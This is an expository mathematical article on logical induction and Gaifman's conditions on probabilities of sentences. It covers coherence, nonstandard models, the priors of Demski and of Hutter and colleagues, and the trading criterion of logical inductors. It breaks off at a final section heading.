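# Logical Induction and Gaifman's Conditions on Probabilities of Sentences

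## Gaifman's two conditions: coherence and the rule for general claims

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including unproved conjectures and the outputs of programs that nobody has finished running. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016). Much of the groundwork is older. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), the logician Haim Gaifman treated probability as a function on the sentences of a formal language, and two requirements on such functions go back to that work. Coherence requires probabilities to be consistent with what can be proved, so every theorem gets probability 1. The Gaifman condition ties the probability of a general claim ("every number has this property") to the probabilities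 of its instances. The reasoners of the 2016 theory come to satisfy coherence in the limit of unlimited thinking, but not the Gaifman condition.

A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is either true or false in any structure. For example, "for every x, x + 0 = x" is a sentence, but "x > 3" is not, because its truth depends on x. Most of the examples concern Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. We assume throughout that PA is consistent. Each number has a name in the language, called its numeral, so if x is the only free variable in ψ(x), then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all sentences.

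Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. But people always describe events in some language, and Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, point out that one can therefore identify an event with the sentence that describes it. This lets the theory take account of the sentence's form, especially its quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". Rudolf Carnap had tried something similar in the 1940s with a much poorer language that had names and a few one-place predicates but no quantifiers.

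### Why a coherent reasoner already knows every theorem

Mathematicians hold degrees of belief about questions that have definite answers. For example, the density of primes near N is roughly 1/ln N, so someone who has not tried dividing a particular hundred-digit number can reasonably assign a probability of about 1 in 230 to its being prime. Yet whether the number is prime is already determined, and a long enough calculation would settle it without any new observations.

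Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind with the example of a computer whose program the reasoner knows. The reasoner may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input. Or the reasoner may know the input but still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and the reasoner hasn't done the calculation. Bayes' theorem handles the first kind of uncertainty well but doesn't help with the second.

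If A implies B, the laws of probability require the probability of A to be at most that of B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, a finite calculation proves it, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument makes the reasoner certain of its negation. Anyone who obeys the laws of probability is therefore already certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

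I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. The problem also weakens the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability, according to which a reasoner who breaks the laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker can build such a set just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, which is little evidence that the reasoner is irrational. Ian Hacking and others proposed suspending the law about implications until somebody has proved the implication. But then nothing determines what the probabilities should be before the proof, when they are most useful. Garrabrant and colleagues require coherence only of the beliefs that a reasoner would approach with infinite time to think.

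### Coherence

Fix a theory T, such as PA. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it obeys three rules:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
3. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, assume only the first and third, since the second follows from them. The sentences φ and "not φ" exclude each other and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so their probabilities add up to 1. If T refutes φ, then "not φ" has probability 1 and φ has probability 0. The law about implications also follows. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) is at most 1, which means P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

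A completion of T is a consistent extension of T that decides every sentence of the language. If we spread a total weight of 1 over the completions and let P(φ) be the weight of those that contain φ, then P satisfies all three rules. Theorems get probability 1 because every completion contains them, refutable sentences get probability 0 because no completion contains them, and the weights of two mutually exclusive sentences add because no completion contains both.

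Conversely, suppose that P obeys the rules. Let [φ] be the set of completions that contain φ, and give it the weight P(φ). If [φ] and [ψ] are the same set, T proves the two sentences equivalent, and the law about implications, applied in both directions, gives them the same probability. So the weights are well defined, and they add up over any finite number of non-overlapping sets. A probability measure must also add up over infinitely many. A theorem of Carathéodory extends the weights to such a measure, provided that they shrink to 0 along any shrinking sequence of sets [φ0], [φ1], [φ2] and so on whose intersection is empty. This condition always holds here. If no completion lies in all the sets, T together with all the φs is inconsistent, and since a proof of a contradiction has finite length, it uses only finitely many of them. Because the sequence is shrinking, one of the sets is therefore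 already empty and has weight 0. Gaifman and Snir use the same argument for the structures that they study.

So being coherent is the same as being uncertain about which completion is the right one.

### The Gaifman condition

The second requirement concerns quantifiers. For every formula ψ(x),

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

The version for existence claims has "or" in place of "and":

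P(there exists x with ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

The two versions of Gaifman's condition follow from each other by negation. Gaifman and Snir show that once P has values on the sentences without quantifiers, the condition determines its values on all the others, one layer of quantifiers at a time.

Coherence alone does not guarantee the Gaifman condition, even though a coherent P comes from a countably additive measure on completions. By countable additivity, the limit on the right-hand side equals the weight of the completions that contain every one of the sentences ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. The left-hand side is the weight of the completions that contain "for every x, ψ(x)". Any completion that contains the general claim also contains all the instances, so the left side is never larger than the right. But some completions may contain all the instances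 and also the sentence "there exists an x without ψ". The Gaifman condition holds for ψ exactly when those completions have weight zero.

Such completions exist because first-order axioms cannot single out the natural numbers. We can add to PA a new name c, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary natural numbers, called the standard model, satisfy PA and any finite selection of these new axioms if c is a large enough number. A contradiction would need only a finite selection, so the whole list is consistent and has a model. That model satisfies PA and contains an element larger than anything a numeral names. In such a nonstandard model, a property can hold of everything named by a numeral and fail for some larger element, which is why the completions are not contradictory. Thoralf Skolem introduced nonstandard models of arithmetic, and Gaifman (2004), in *Non-Standard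 Models in a Broader Perspective*, reports that Skolem saw them as evidence that purely deductive methods cannot capture the intended interpretation.

Whether one should want the condition therefore depends on what "every" ranges over. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from the other rules if we allow only structures in which every object has a name. They also explain why this restriction appeals to people who study induction. If the swans that anyone will ever meet form a sequence, then "all swans are white" means that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty about the claim should remain after all those observations. In arithmetic the restriction has much stronger effects, because it leaves only the standard model.

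### A sentence that coherence leaves open

Let Con(PA) be the sentence "for every x, x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". The coding is a mechanical scheme that turns finite strings of symbols into numbers. To test an instance, we decode the number and check whether the result is a correct proof ending in 0 = 1. Con(PA) is therefore a Pi-1 sentence, a general claim for which a finite computation can check each instance.

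Since PA is consistent, no natural number codes a proof of 0 = 1. PA can verify this for each particular number, so it proves every instance of Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it does not prove Con(PA) itself. It does not refute Con(PA) either, because its axioms and Con(PA) are all true of the ordinary natural numbers. Some completions of PA therefore contain Con(PA), and others contain its negation. In any model of a completion that contains the negation, some element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". No numeral names this element, and it does not code an actual finite proof, so its existence does not make PA inconsistent.

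Coherence permits any probability for Con(PA). For example, giving weight 0.7 to a completion that contains the sentence and 0.3 to one that doesn't produces a coherent P with P(Con(PA)) = 0.7. Weights of 0 and 1 also work. The Gaifman condition requires P(Con(PA)) = 1, because each instance is a theorem, so every finite conjunction of instances is a theorem with probability 1, and P(Con(PA)) must equal the limit of these probabilities.

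The same reasoning applies to every sentence of arithmetic. PA settles all sentences that a finite computation can check, so coherence gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones 0. If every instance of a "for every" claim is true, each finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the general claim probability 1. If one instance is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, and so does the general claim. "There exists" claims work the same way, and the argument can be repeated for each added quantifier. Mercier and colleagues prove that a function that is coherent over PA and meets the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences that are true in the standard model, and 0 to the others. Coherence alone makes the reasoner certain of every theorem, but adding the Gaifman condition removes all uncertainty about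 arithmetic, including about sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute.

### Learning from instances

The condition is less restrictive when the language includes a predicate that the axioms do not mention. For example, we can add a predicate W to the language of arithmetic, where W(n) means that the nth swan is white. PA does not determine which swans are white, so P can spread probability over many possible patterns.

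Write G for "for every x, W(x)" and C(n) for the conjunction W(0) and … and W(n). Since G implies C(n), the probability of both together is simply P(G), and the conditional probability of the general claim after n + 1 white swans is

P(G given C(n)) = P(G) / P(C(n)).

Suppose that P(G) = 0.3 and that the growing conjunctions have probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0.32 and so on, falling towards 0.3 as the Gaifman condition requires. The conditional probability of G then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.94 and approaches 1, so the reasoner learns the generalization from its instances. If the probabilities of the conjunctions instead level off at 0.4, the conditional probability never rises above 0.75, however many white swans the reasoner observes. The difference of 0.1 between 0.4 and P(G) is the probability assigned to completions in which every numbered swan is white but some unnumbered object in the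 domain is not, a possibility that no observation of a numbered swan can exclude.

The third case is P(G) = 0. The ratio is then 0 at every step, and the Gaifman condition doesn't help. If P treats the colors as independent tosses of a fair coin, for example, the conjunctions have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. G implies every one of them and so can't be more probable than any of them, which means coherence alone forces P(G) to be 0. Gaifman and Snir call such zeros on consistent sentences a kind of dogmatism, since no evidence can undo them. Learning a general claim from its instances therefore requires both the Gaifman condition and a positive starting probability.

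Gaifman and Snir also prove a broader result for probabilities that meet the condition. As evidence about individual cases accumulates, the conditional probability of any sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the starting probabilities gave zero weight. They call this an inner justification because the starting probabilities determine which worlds count as exceptions. Without further assumptions, there is no estimate of how long the learning takes.

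Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to a reasoner who thinks over time. Their requirement, Gaifman inductivity, is that belief in a Pi-1 sentence should approach certainty as the examples seen come to include all examples. Checking instances of Con(PA) differs from counting swans because a coherent P already gives every instance probability 1, so conditioning on the instances changes nothing. A reasoner whose beliefs have settled at P(Con(PA)) = 0.7 stays there however many numbers it checks. If a reasoner's beliefs converge to a coherent P, inductivity for Con(PA) therefore requires that P(Con(PA)) = 1, as the Gaifman condition does.

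### What goes back to 1964

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman's 1964 paper with first stating coherence formally and with proposing inductivity. The historical remarks in Gaifman and Snir support the first credit fairly well. They trace the idea of putting arbitrary probabilities on a full first-order language to that paper and to Gaifman's abstract for a 1960 congress. The 1964 paper started from pure logic and an arbitrary set, possibly uncountable, with a name for each of its members, rather than from PA. The version of coherence used in logical induction depends on what a theory such as PA can prove, and allows for objects without names.

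In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues credit the limit condition to the 1964 paper, as do Mercier and colleagues, but Gaifman and Snir place its first appearance in the 1960 abstract. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition after Gaifman in their 1966 paper *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, which extended the approach to languages with infinitely long sentences. In *Can logic be combined with probability?* (2009), Howson counts the work of Gaifman and of Scott and Krauss as the start of a model theory for probabilities.

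Attributing inductivity to Gaifman is less exact. The equation that these accounts trace to the early 1960s concerns a single probability function, not a reasoner who meets examples one after another. Learning follows from the equation by one division when the general claim's probability starts above zero, so the attribution is natural enough. But the general theorem on growing evidence appears in the 1982 paper with Snir, and the demand on a reasoner's beliefs over time is probably best read as a later use of Gaifman's equation.

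## Earlier distributions over sentences, and what no computation can approximate

Garrabrant and colleagues single out two earlier proposals for assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. Abram Demski's distribution is coherent but fails the Gaifman condition. It is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each probability, although nobody can compute how close a given guess is. The distribution of Hutter and colleagues satisfies the Gaifman condition, but no program can approximate it even in this loose sense. No coherent distribution over PA can both be limit-computable and satisfy the Gaifman condition.

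### Demski's random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski started from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which assigns probabilities to sequences of bits by feeding random input to a general-purpose computer. The prior can be applied to a language by numbering its sentences and letting the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true. However, it ignores what the bits mean, so even after a reasoner accepts A, some probability remains on sequences in which "not A" is also true. Demski therefore built the logic into the random process.

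Demski's process draws sentences from a random grammar that generates them symbol by symbol, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. It keeps each new sentence that is consistent with everything kept so far, discards the others, and continues forever. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually kept. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, restates the process with chances proportional to 2^−length. Demski works in pure first-order logic, but we can get a distribution over PA by starting with PA's axioms among the kept sentences.

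Demski's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they form a measure over completions of PA. For any sentence φ, at least one of φ and "not φ" is consistent with the theory at every stage, and each has a fixed positive chance of being drawn next. With probability 1, the process therefore eventually keeps one of them, and it can never keep both, so the finished theory is a completion of PA. The probabilities are also non-dogmatic, meaning that only refutable sentences get probability 0 and only provable ones get 1, because any sentence that PA does not refute has a positive chance of being drawn first.

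No computer can run this process exactly. A search for a contradiction stops if there is one but otherwise runs forever, so it can never establish that the theory is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the exact process needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops.

Demski's algorithm approximates the probability of A in rounds. In round t, it draws sentences until A or "not A" appears. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the search misses fewer contradictions as t grows. Demski proves that the share of rounds ending in A converges to the exact probability. A program could also calculate the probabilities of the draws instead of sampling them, so the distribution is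 limit-computable.

The approximation also handles some of the uncertainty that logical omniscience leaves out. If PA proves a general claim but the proof is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the claim like an unprovable one. Demski expects the claim's probability to rise as more instances turn out true, though the paper does not make this precise.

In the limit, however, a universal sentence can have probability below 1 even when all its instances have probability 1. Let N be the negation of Con(PA), "some x codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". PA does not refute N, so the process keeps N if it is the first sentence drawn. This happens with some fixed probability q > 0, so the probability of Con(PA) is at most 1 − q. The Gaifman condition requires it to be 1, because PA proves every instance of Con(PA). The same argument applies whenever N has positive probability, so every non-dogmatic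 coherent distribution over PA violates the Gaifman condition.

The same limit applies to the swan example in the previous section. Consider the sentence "N, and W(x) holds of exactly those x that do not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". It is consistent with PA, and together with PA it implies W(0), W(1), W(2) and so on, but also "some x lacks W". If the chance of drawing this sentence first is r, the conditional probability of "for every x, W(x)" never exceeds 1 − r, however many white swans the reasoner observes. Demski acknowledges at the end of the paper that general claims do not approach probability 1, and says that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases.

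Hahn describes a different defect, which Paul Christiano noticed. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the swans numbered 1 to 10^100 are white, and knows nothing else about them. Each swan should then be white with probability 0.9. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each swan. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has used up all the non-white swans that the statement allows, and it has to make the rest white. But it tends to reach swans whose numbers have short descriptions first, so swan number 1 gets a probability of about 0.5, as does any swan whose number is huge but has a short formula. Even so, Hahn judges Demski's proposal closer to satisfactory than that of Hutter and colleagues.

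### A distribution that confirms general claims

Hutter and colleagues sought a prior that can learn general claims from their instances. They work in higher-order logic, where quantifiers can range over properties and functions as well as individuals, and they require the Gaifman condition. This condition rules out full non-dogmatism. For example, in a language with one predicate p and a single name, a, the sentence "a has p, but something lacks p" is consistent. But under the Gaifman condition its probability depends only on named objects. The only one is a, which can't both have p and lack it, so the sentence gets probability 0.

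The weaker requirement is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero does not happen. It requires positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. In such a model, if some object lacks a property that the language can define, then some named object lacks it too, so a general claim can't fail only for unnamed objects.

The sentences that have a separating model can be listed as χ1, χ2, χ3 and so on. For each χi, the construction uses one separating model in which χi is true and gives that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Each χi has positive probability because its own model contributes. The Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model is separating,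 so a general claim is true in one of them exactly when all its named instances are.

A distribution confirms a general claim if the claim's conditional probability tends to 1 as we condition on more of its instances. Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution confirms every general claim that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the Cournot condition. Sufficiency follows from the ratio P(G)/P(C(n)) in the swan example.

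For the converse, we can write any sentence ψ as the general claim "for every x, ψ and x = x". Confirming this claim requires a positive starting probability, which gives the Cournot condition. Confirmation also gives the Gaifman equation for each claim "for every x, φ(x)" that has a separating model. If the claim has no separating model, then for some name t the sentence χ, "φ fails at t", has one. The claim "for every x, φ(x) or χ" then has one too, so the equation holds for it. Since χ excludes "for every x, φ(x)", we can subtract the probability of χ from both sides, which leaves the equation for φ.

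A computer can't follow this recipe because it has no general way to find out which sentences have models, let alone separating ones. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the distribution has no computable approximation either. As the previous section explained, a reasoner that satisfies the Gaifman condition and is certain of PA's axioms has no uncertainty about arithmetic.

### Why the full Gaifman condition amounts to truth

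Mercier and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of quantifiers. A Sigma-1 sentence has the form "there exists x with ψ(x)", where a finite computation can check each ψ(n). A Pi-2 sentence has the form "for every x there exists y with ψ(x, y)", and a Sigma-2 sentence has the form "there exists x such that for every y, ψ(x, y)". Each further alternation between "for every" and "there exists" raises the number in the name by one. PA proves each sentence of arithmetic equivalent to a sentence in one of these forms.

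The theorem's second condition contains a misprint. It multiplies the probabilities of two exclusive sentences where it should add them, as the proof does. A function that gives every sentence probability 1 would meet the printed conditions, so the printed theorem would be false.

Let P be coherent over PA and satisfy the Gaifman condition. Coherence alone guarantees the right probabilities for sentences that a finite computation can check and for true Sigma-1 sentences, but not for false Sigma-1 sentences. If PA can't refute a false Sigma-1 sentence, as with N, coherence allows it any probability. But PA refutes every finite disjunction of the sentence's instances, so these disjunctions all have probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, the sentence's probability is the limit of theirs, which is also 0. Pi-1 sentences then get the right probabilities because their negations are Sigma-1, and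 the same two steps work for each higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

The published proof starts with the Sigma-1 sentences. Its only justification for this step is that PA can prove the true ones, which does not cover the false ones. Starting instead with the sentences that a finite computation can check fixes this problem.

So P is truth in the standard model, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true sentences. A standard method for building self-referential sentences would then give a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "True does not hold of the code of L". L would be true exactly if it were not true, which is impossible. If some formula defined P, "P(x) = 1" would serve as True(x), so no formula defines P.

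This means that no program can compute P, even as the limit of its guesses, because every limit-computable function has a defining formula in arithmetic. A halting oracle would not help, since arithmetic can describe its answers too. The same holds for a second oracle that decides halting for programs that use the first, and for any finite sequence of oracles built this way.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this obstacle in 1982, and Mercier and colleagues discuss their attempt to get around it. Gaifman and Snir proposed calling a distribution definable if arithmetic can define its values on the quantifier-free sentences about empirical predicates such as W. These values determine all the others. Independent tosses of a fair coin count as definable, since the chance of any finite pattern is easy to calculate. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then leaves out the arithmetic, which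 was the reason for using a rich language. The objection seems right if the aim is to reason about mathematical claims, though the proposal still makes sense for someone who treats arithmetic as known background.

### How simple a coherent distribution can be

If the Gaifman condition is not required, a coherent distribution can be limit-computable, as Demski's prior shows. Mercier and colleagues give a simpler example. Their construction goes through all the sentences in a fixed order, adding each one to PA if it is consistent with PA and the earlier additions, and adding its negation otherwise. A program can treat each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction, then switch to the negation and redo the later choices. It revises each choice only finitely often, so the resulting completion of PA is limit-computable.

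Giving probability 1 to the sentences in this completion and 0 to all others is coherent, but conditioning never changes these probabilities. Mercier and colleagues therefore give positive weights to several completions that start from different assumptions about the empirical predicates, and mix them. The mixture is still limit-computable, and conditioning on evidence can change its probabilities.

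No coherent distribution is lower in the hierarchy. *Inductive Coherence (2016)* had noted that no computable distribution is coherent. Mercier and colleagues also rule out distributions that a program can approximate only from below or only from above. A program that could approximate a coherent P from one side could also compute it, because a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on the probability of φ, and vice versa.

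Their proof extracts a completion from P. Suppose that we have chosen some sentences whose conjunction C has positive probability, and that φ is next on the list. By coherence,

P(C) = P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ),

so at least one of the two terms is positive. We calculate both more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0, and choose φ or "not φ" accordingly. Every finite set of choices has positive probability and is therefore consistent with PA, so the choices together form a completion. If P were computable, the completion would be too, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it, rules that out.

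Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability useless in practice because the guess at any finite stage may be far too high or too low. This complaint is fair when the guesses only have to converge eventually. Logical induction also has poor bounds on convergence, but it constrains the guesses made along the way.

### Certainty about true Pi-1 sentences only

The full Gaifman condition covers claims with any number of quantifiers. A weaker condition requires only that P give probability 1 to every true Pi-1 sentence, such as Con(PA). On its own, this is easy to achieve in the limit, because a program can guess 1 for each Pi-1 sentence and switch to 0 if it finds a counterexample. The difficulty comes from requiring P to be coherent as well.

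Suppose that P is coherent over PA, limit-computable and certain of every true Pi-1 sentence. With a halting oracle, we could compute P to any accuracy. We would ask the oracle whether the guesses ever move by more than a given amount after stage n, and raise n until the answer is no. We could then extract a completion X from P as before. X would contain every true Pi-1 sentence, because their negations have probability 0 and we never choose them.

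X would also be limit-computable, because a program can stand in for the oracle by assuming that every computation runs forever until it sees it stop. So some program makes guesses about which sentences belong to X, and for each sentence the guesses are eventually right. Now build a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "for every t, some guess after stage t puts S outside X". The guesses about S settle after some stage s, and there are two cases:

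- If they settle on "inside", then "every guess about S after stage s is 'inside'" is a true Pi-1 sentence, so X contains it. It implies "not S", so X contains "not S". But the guesses are right, so X contains S as well, and X is inconsistent.
- If they settle on "outside", then "every guess about S after stage s is 'outside'" is a true Pi-1 sentence, so X contains it. It implies S, so X contains S, and the guesses are wrong.

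Both cases are impossible, so no such P exists. This is why computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity can't all hold, as Garrabrant and colleagues state. This obstacle is much lower in the tower of oracles than Tarski's, though. The second oracle could decide whether a sentence is consistent with PA and all the true Pi-1 sentences, and so could build a suitable completion one sentence at a time.

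Relaxing coherence doesn't help much. Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about this at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the abstract in its *New report*. They assume a computable sequence of probabilities that converges, a limit of 1 for every true Pi-1 sentence, and "some plausible coherence properties", which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as a very weak form of coherence in the limit. Under these assumptions, some short true Pi-2 sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. Shortness matters because a long sentence can be improbable merely by making many separate uncertain claims.

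The argument for a variant of S needs only one coherence condition, that a sentence gets probability 0 if a sentence with probability 1 refutes it. Let Pn(φ) be the nth guess at the probability of φ, and let R be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the Pi-2 sentence "for every m ≥ 1 there exists n > m with Pn(R) < 1/m". If R were false, then for some m all the guesses for R after the mth would be at least 1/m, and so would their limit. But "all the guesses for R after the mth are at least 1/m" would then be a true Pi-1 sentence with limiting probability 1. Since this sentence refutes R, the limit for R would be 0, which contradicts the bound of 1/m, so R is true.

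So R is true, but its probability falls below every 1/m and converges to 0. PA does not refute R, since R is true in the standard model, so the distribution is dogmatic. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore report Sawin and Demski's result as a conflict with non-dogmatism. Their own algorithm is non-dogmatic but does not satisfy Gaifman inductivity.

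## How the trading test produces coherence in the limit

Demski's approximation already shows that a computable reasoner's beliefs can converge to a coherent distribution. But convergence alone is a weak requirement. Suppose the reasoner needs a thousand days to run a program called prg on the input 7. For the first 999 days, the reasoner could be certain both that prg(7) = 0 and that prg(7) = 1, and then adopt the right answer when the run ends. Its beliefs would still be coherent in the limit, because the limit doesn't depend on any finite number of days.

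*Inductive Coherence* objects that this defeats the purpose of having probabilities for computations that are too large to run. Requiring the reasoner to give probability 1 on day n to every theorem with a proof of length n or less doesn't help, because the reasoner could still assign any probability to a sentence until its proof was found.

### Conditions on a sequence of guesses

No computable distribution is coherent, so we can't require each day's guesses to be coherent. We can, however, restrict how the guesses behave along a list of sentences. Let Pn(φ) be the probability of φ on day n. A list φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on is efficiently computable if a program can write down φn in time polynomial in n. Sentences can be quick to write down even if they take extremely long to prove. A reasoner is inductively coherent if three conditions hold for all such lists:

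1. The probability of a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, tends to 0.
2. If each φn provably implies φn+1, then Pn(φn) converges.
3. If for each n it is provable that exactly one of φn, ψn and χn is true, then Pn(φn) + Pn(ψn) + Pn(χn) tends to 1.

These conditions imply coherence in the limit because a list may repeat one sentence forever. By the second condition, the probability of any fixed φ converges to some P(φ). If φ is a theorem, applying the third condition to φ and two copies of 0 = 1 gives P(φ) = 1. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the third condition gives one sum for φ, ψ and "neither φ nor ψ", and another for "φ or ψ", "neither φ nor ψ" and 0 = 1. Subtracting one sum from the other gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

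*Inductive Coherence* meets the conditions with a variant of Demski's process that draws random programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps or rejects the whole list, so a single draw can add infinitely many theorems. But the conditions don't capture some patterns that people find obvious. For example, they give no reason to expect a probability near 10% for the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7.

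### A weaker ban on Dutch books

The 2016 theory replaces such lists of conditions with a single test adapted from the Dutch book argument. In that argument, the bookmaker may use any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from a guaranteed loss. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by requiring the bookmaker to choose bets with an efficient program, and by counting the bookmaker as successful only if the winnings can grow without limit while the possible losses stay bounded.

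Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that they designed the theory to meet only two requirements, computability and this approximate safety from Dutch books. Ten other properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner, including coherence in the limit, turned out to follow from these two.

A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each list gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

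A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D1, D2, D3 and so on, each containing the one before. For PA, Dn can be the set of theorems with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences, even an inconsistent one. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dn true and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". These rules treat a sentence that begins with a quantifier as an atom, so a plausible world can make "for every x, ψ(x)" true and ψ(3) false until the deductive process has established that the first implies the second. Treating quantified sentences as atoms also lets a computer check with a truth table whether an assignment to finitely many sentences is still plausible. Over time the deductive process lists the logical axioms for quantifiers along with PA's other theorems, so the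 worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the completions of PA.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that turns the prices through day n into an order to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. Someone who sells a share of φ receives its price and owes $1 if φ is true. A trader is efficient if a program can write the nth formula in time polynomial in n.

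For example, suppose that a trader makes three trades:

- It buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents.
- It sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents.
- It sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, at 98 cents.

The net cost is $2.47. If Dn contains "1 + 1 = 2", the holdings are worth $3 or $4 in every plausible world, depending on Goldbach's conjecture, so the trader is ahead by $0.53 or $1.53. If Dn does not yet contain that sentence, there is also a plausible world in which the trader is down $6.47.

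A trader exploits a market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. It never falls below −$4.50, and it has no upper bound.

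The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### Why a computable market can pass

Traders would be too powerful if their orders could jump when a price crossed a threshold. For example, a sentence χ could be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would win at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices. If a continuous strategy buys χ at one price and sells it at another, it does neither at some price in between.

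Continuous traders can still profit from inconsistencies by trading in proportion to them. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, a trader can buy a tenth of a share of the first and sell a tenth of a share of the second. This earns 1 cent in every plausible world.

The algorithm for building a logical inductor first merges all the efficient traders into one. It lists the traders, makes copies of each with different budgets, and scales down any order that could exceed a copy's budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets weight 2^(−k−b), so the merged trader can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the merged trader would exploit it too.

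The algorithm then looks for prices at which the merged trader can't gain. One way to adjust a price list is to raise each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it gains nothing in any world. A program can search for rational prices close enough to these to limit the gain on day n to 2^−n dollars. The merged trader's gains then add up to less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

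### Why the prices converge

Suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, earning at least 20 cents per round.

This sketch needs two changes. First, the orders must be continuous. The trader can start buying when the price drops below 45 cents and own a full share by the time it reaches 40. It can start selling above 55 cents and have sold everything by 60. It still earns at least 10 cents on each share it resells. Second, the trader must never own more than one share. If it bought and resold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it would make a profit every time, but its possible losses would be unbounded, so it would not count as exploiting the market. With the limit of one share, the trader never risks more than 50 cents and its profits grow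 forever.

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence therefore converges. The limit of Pn(φ) is the limiting belief P∞(φ).

### Why the limit is coherent

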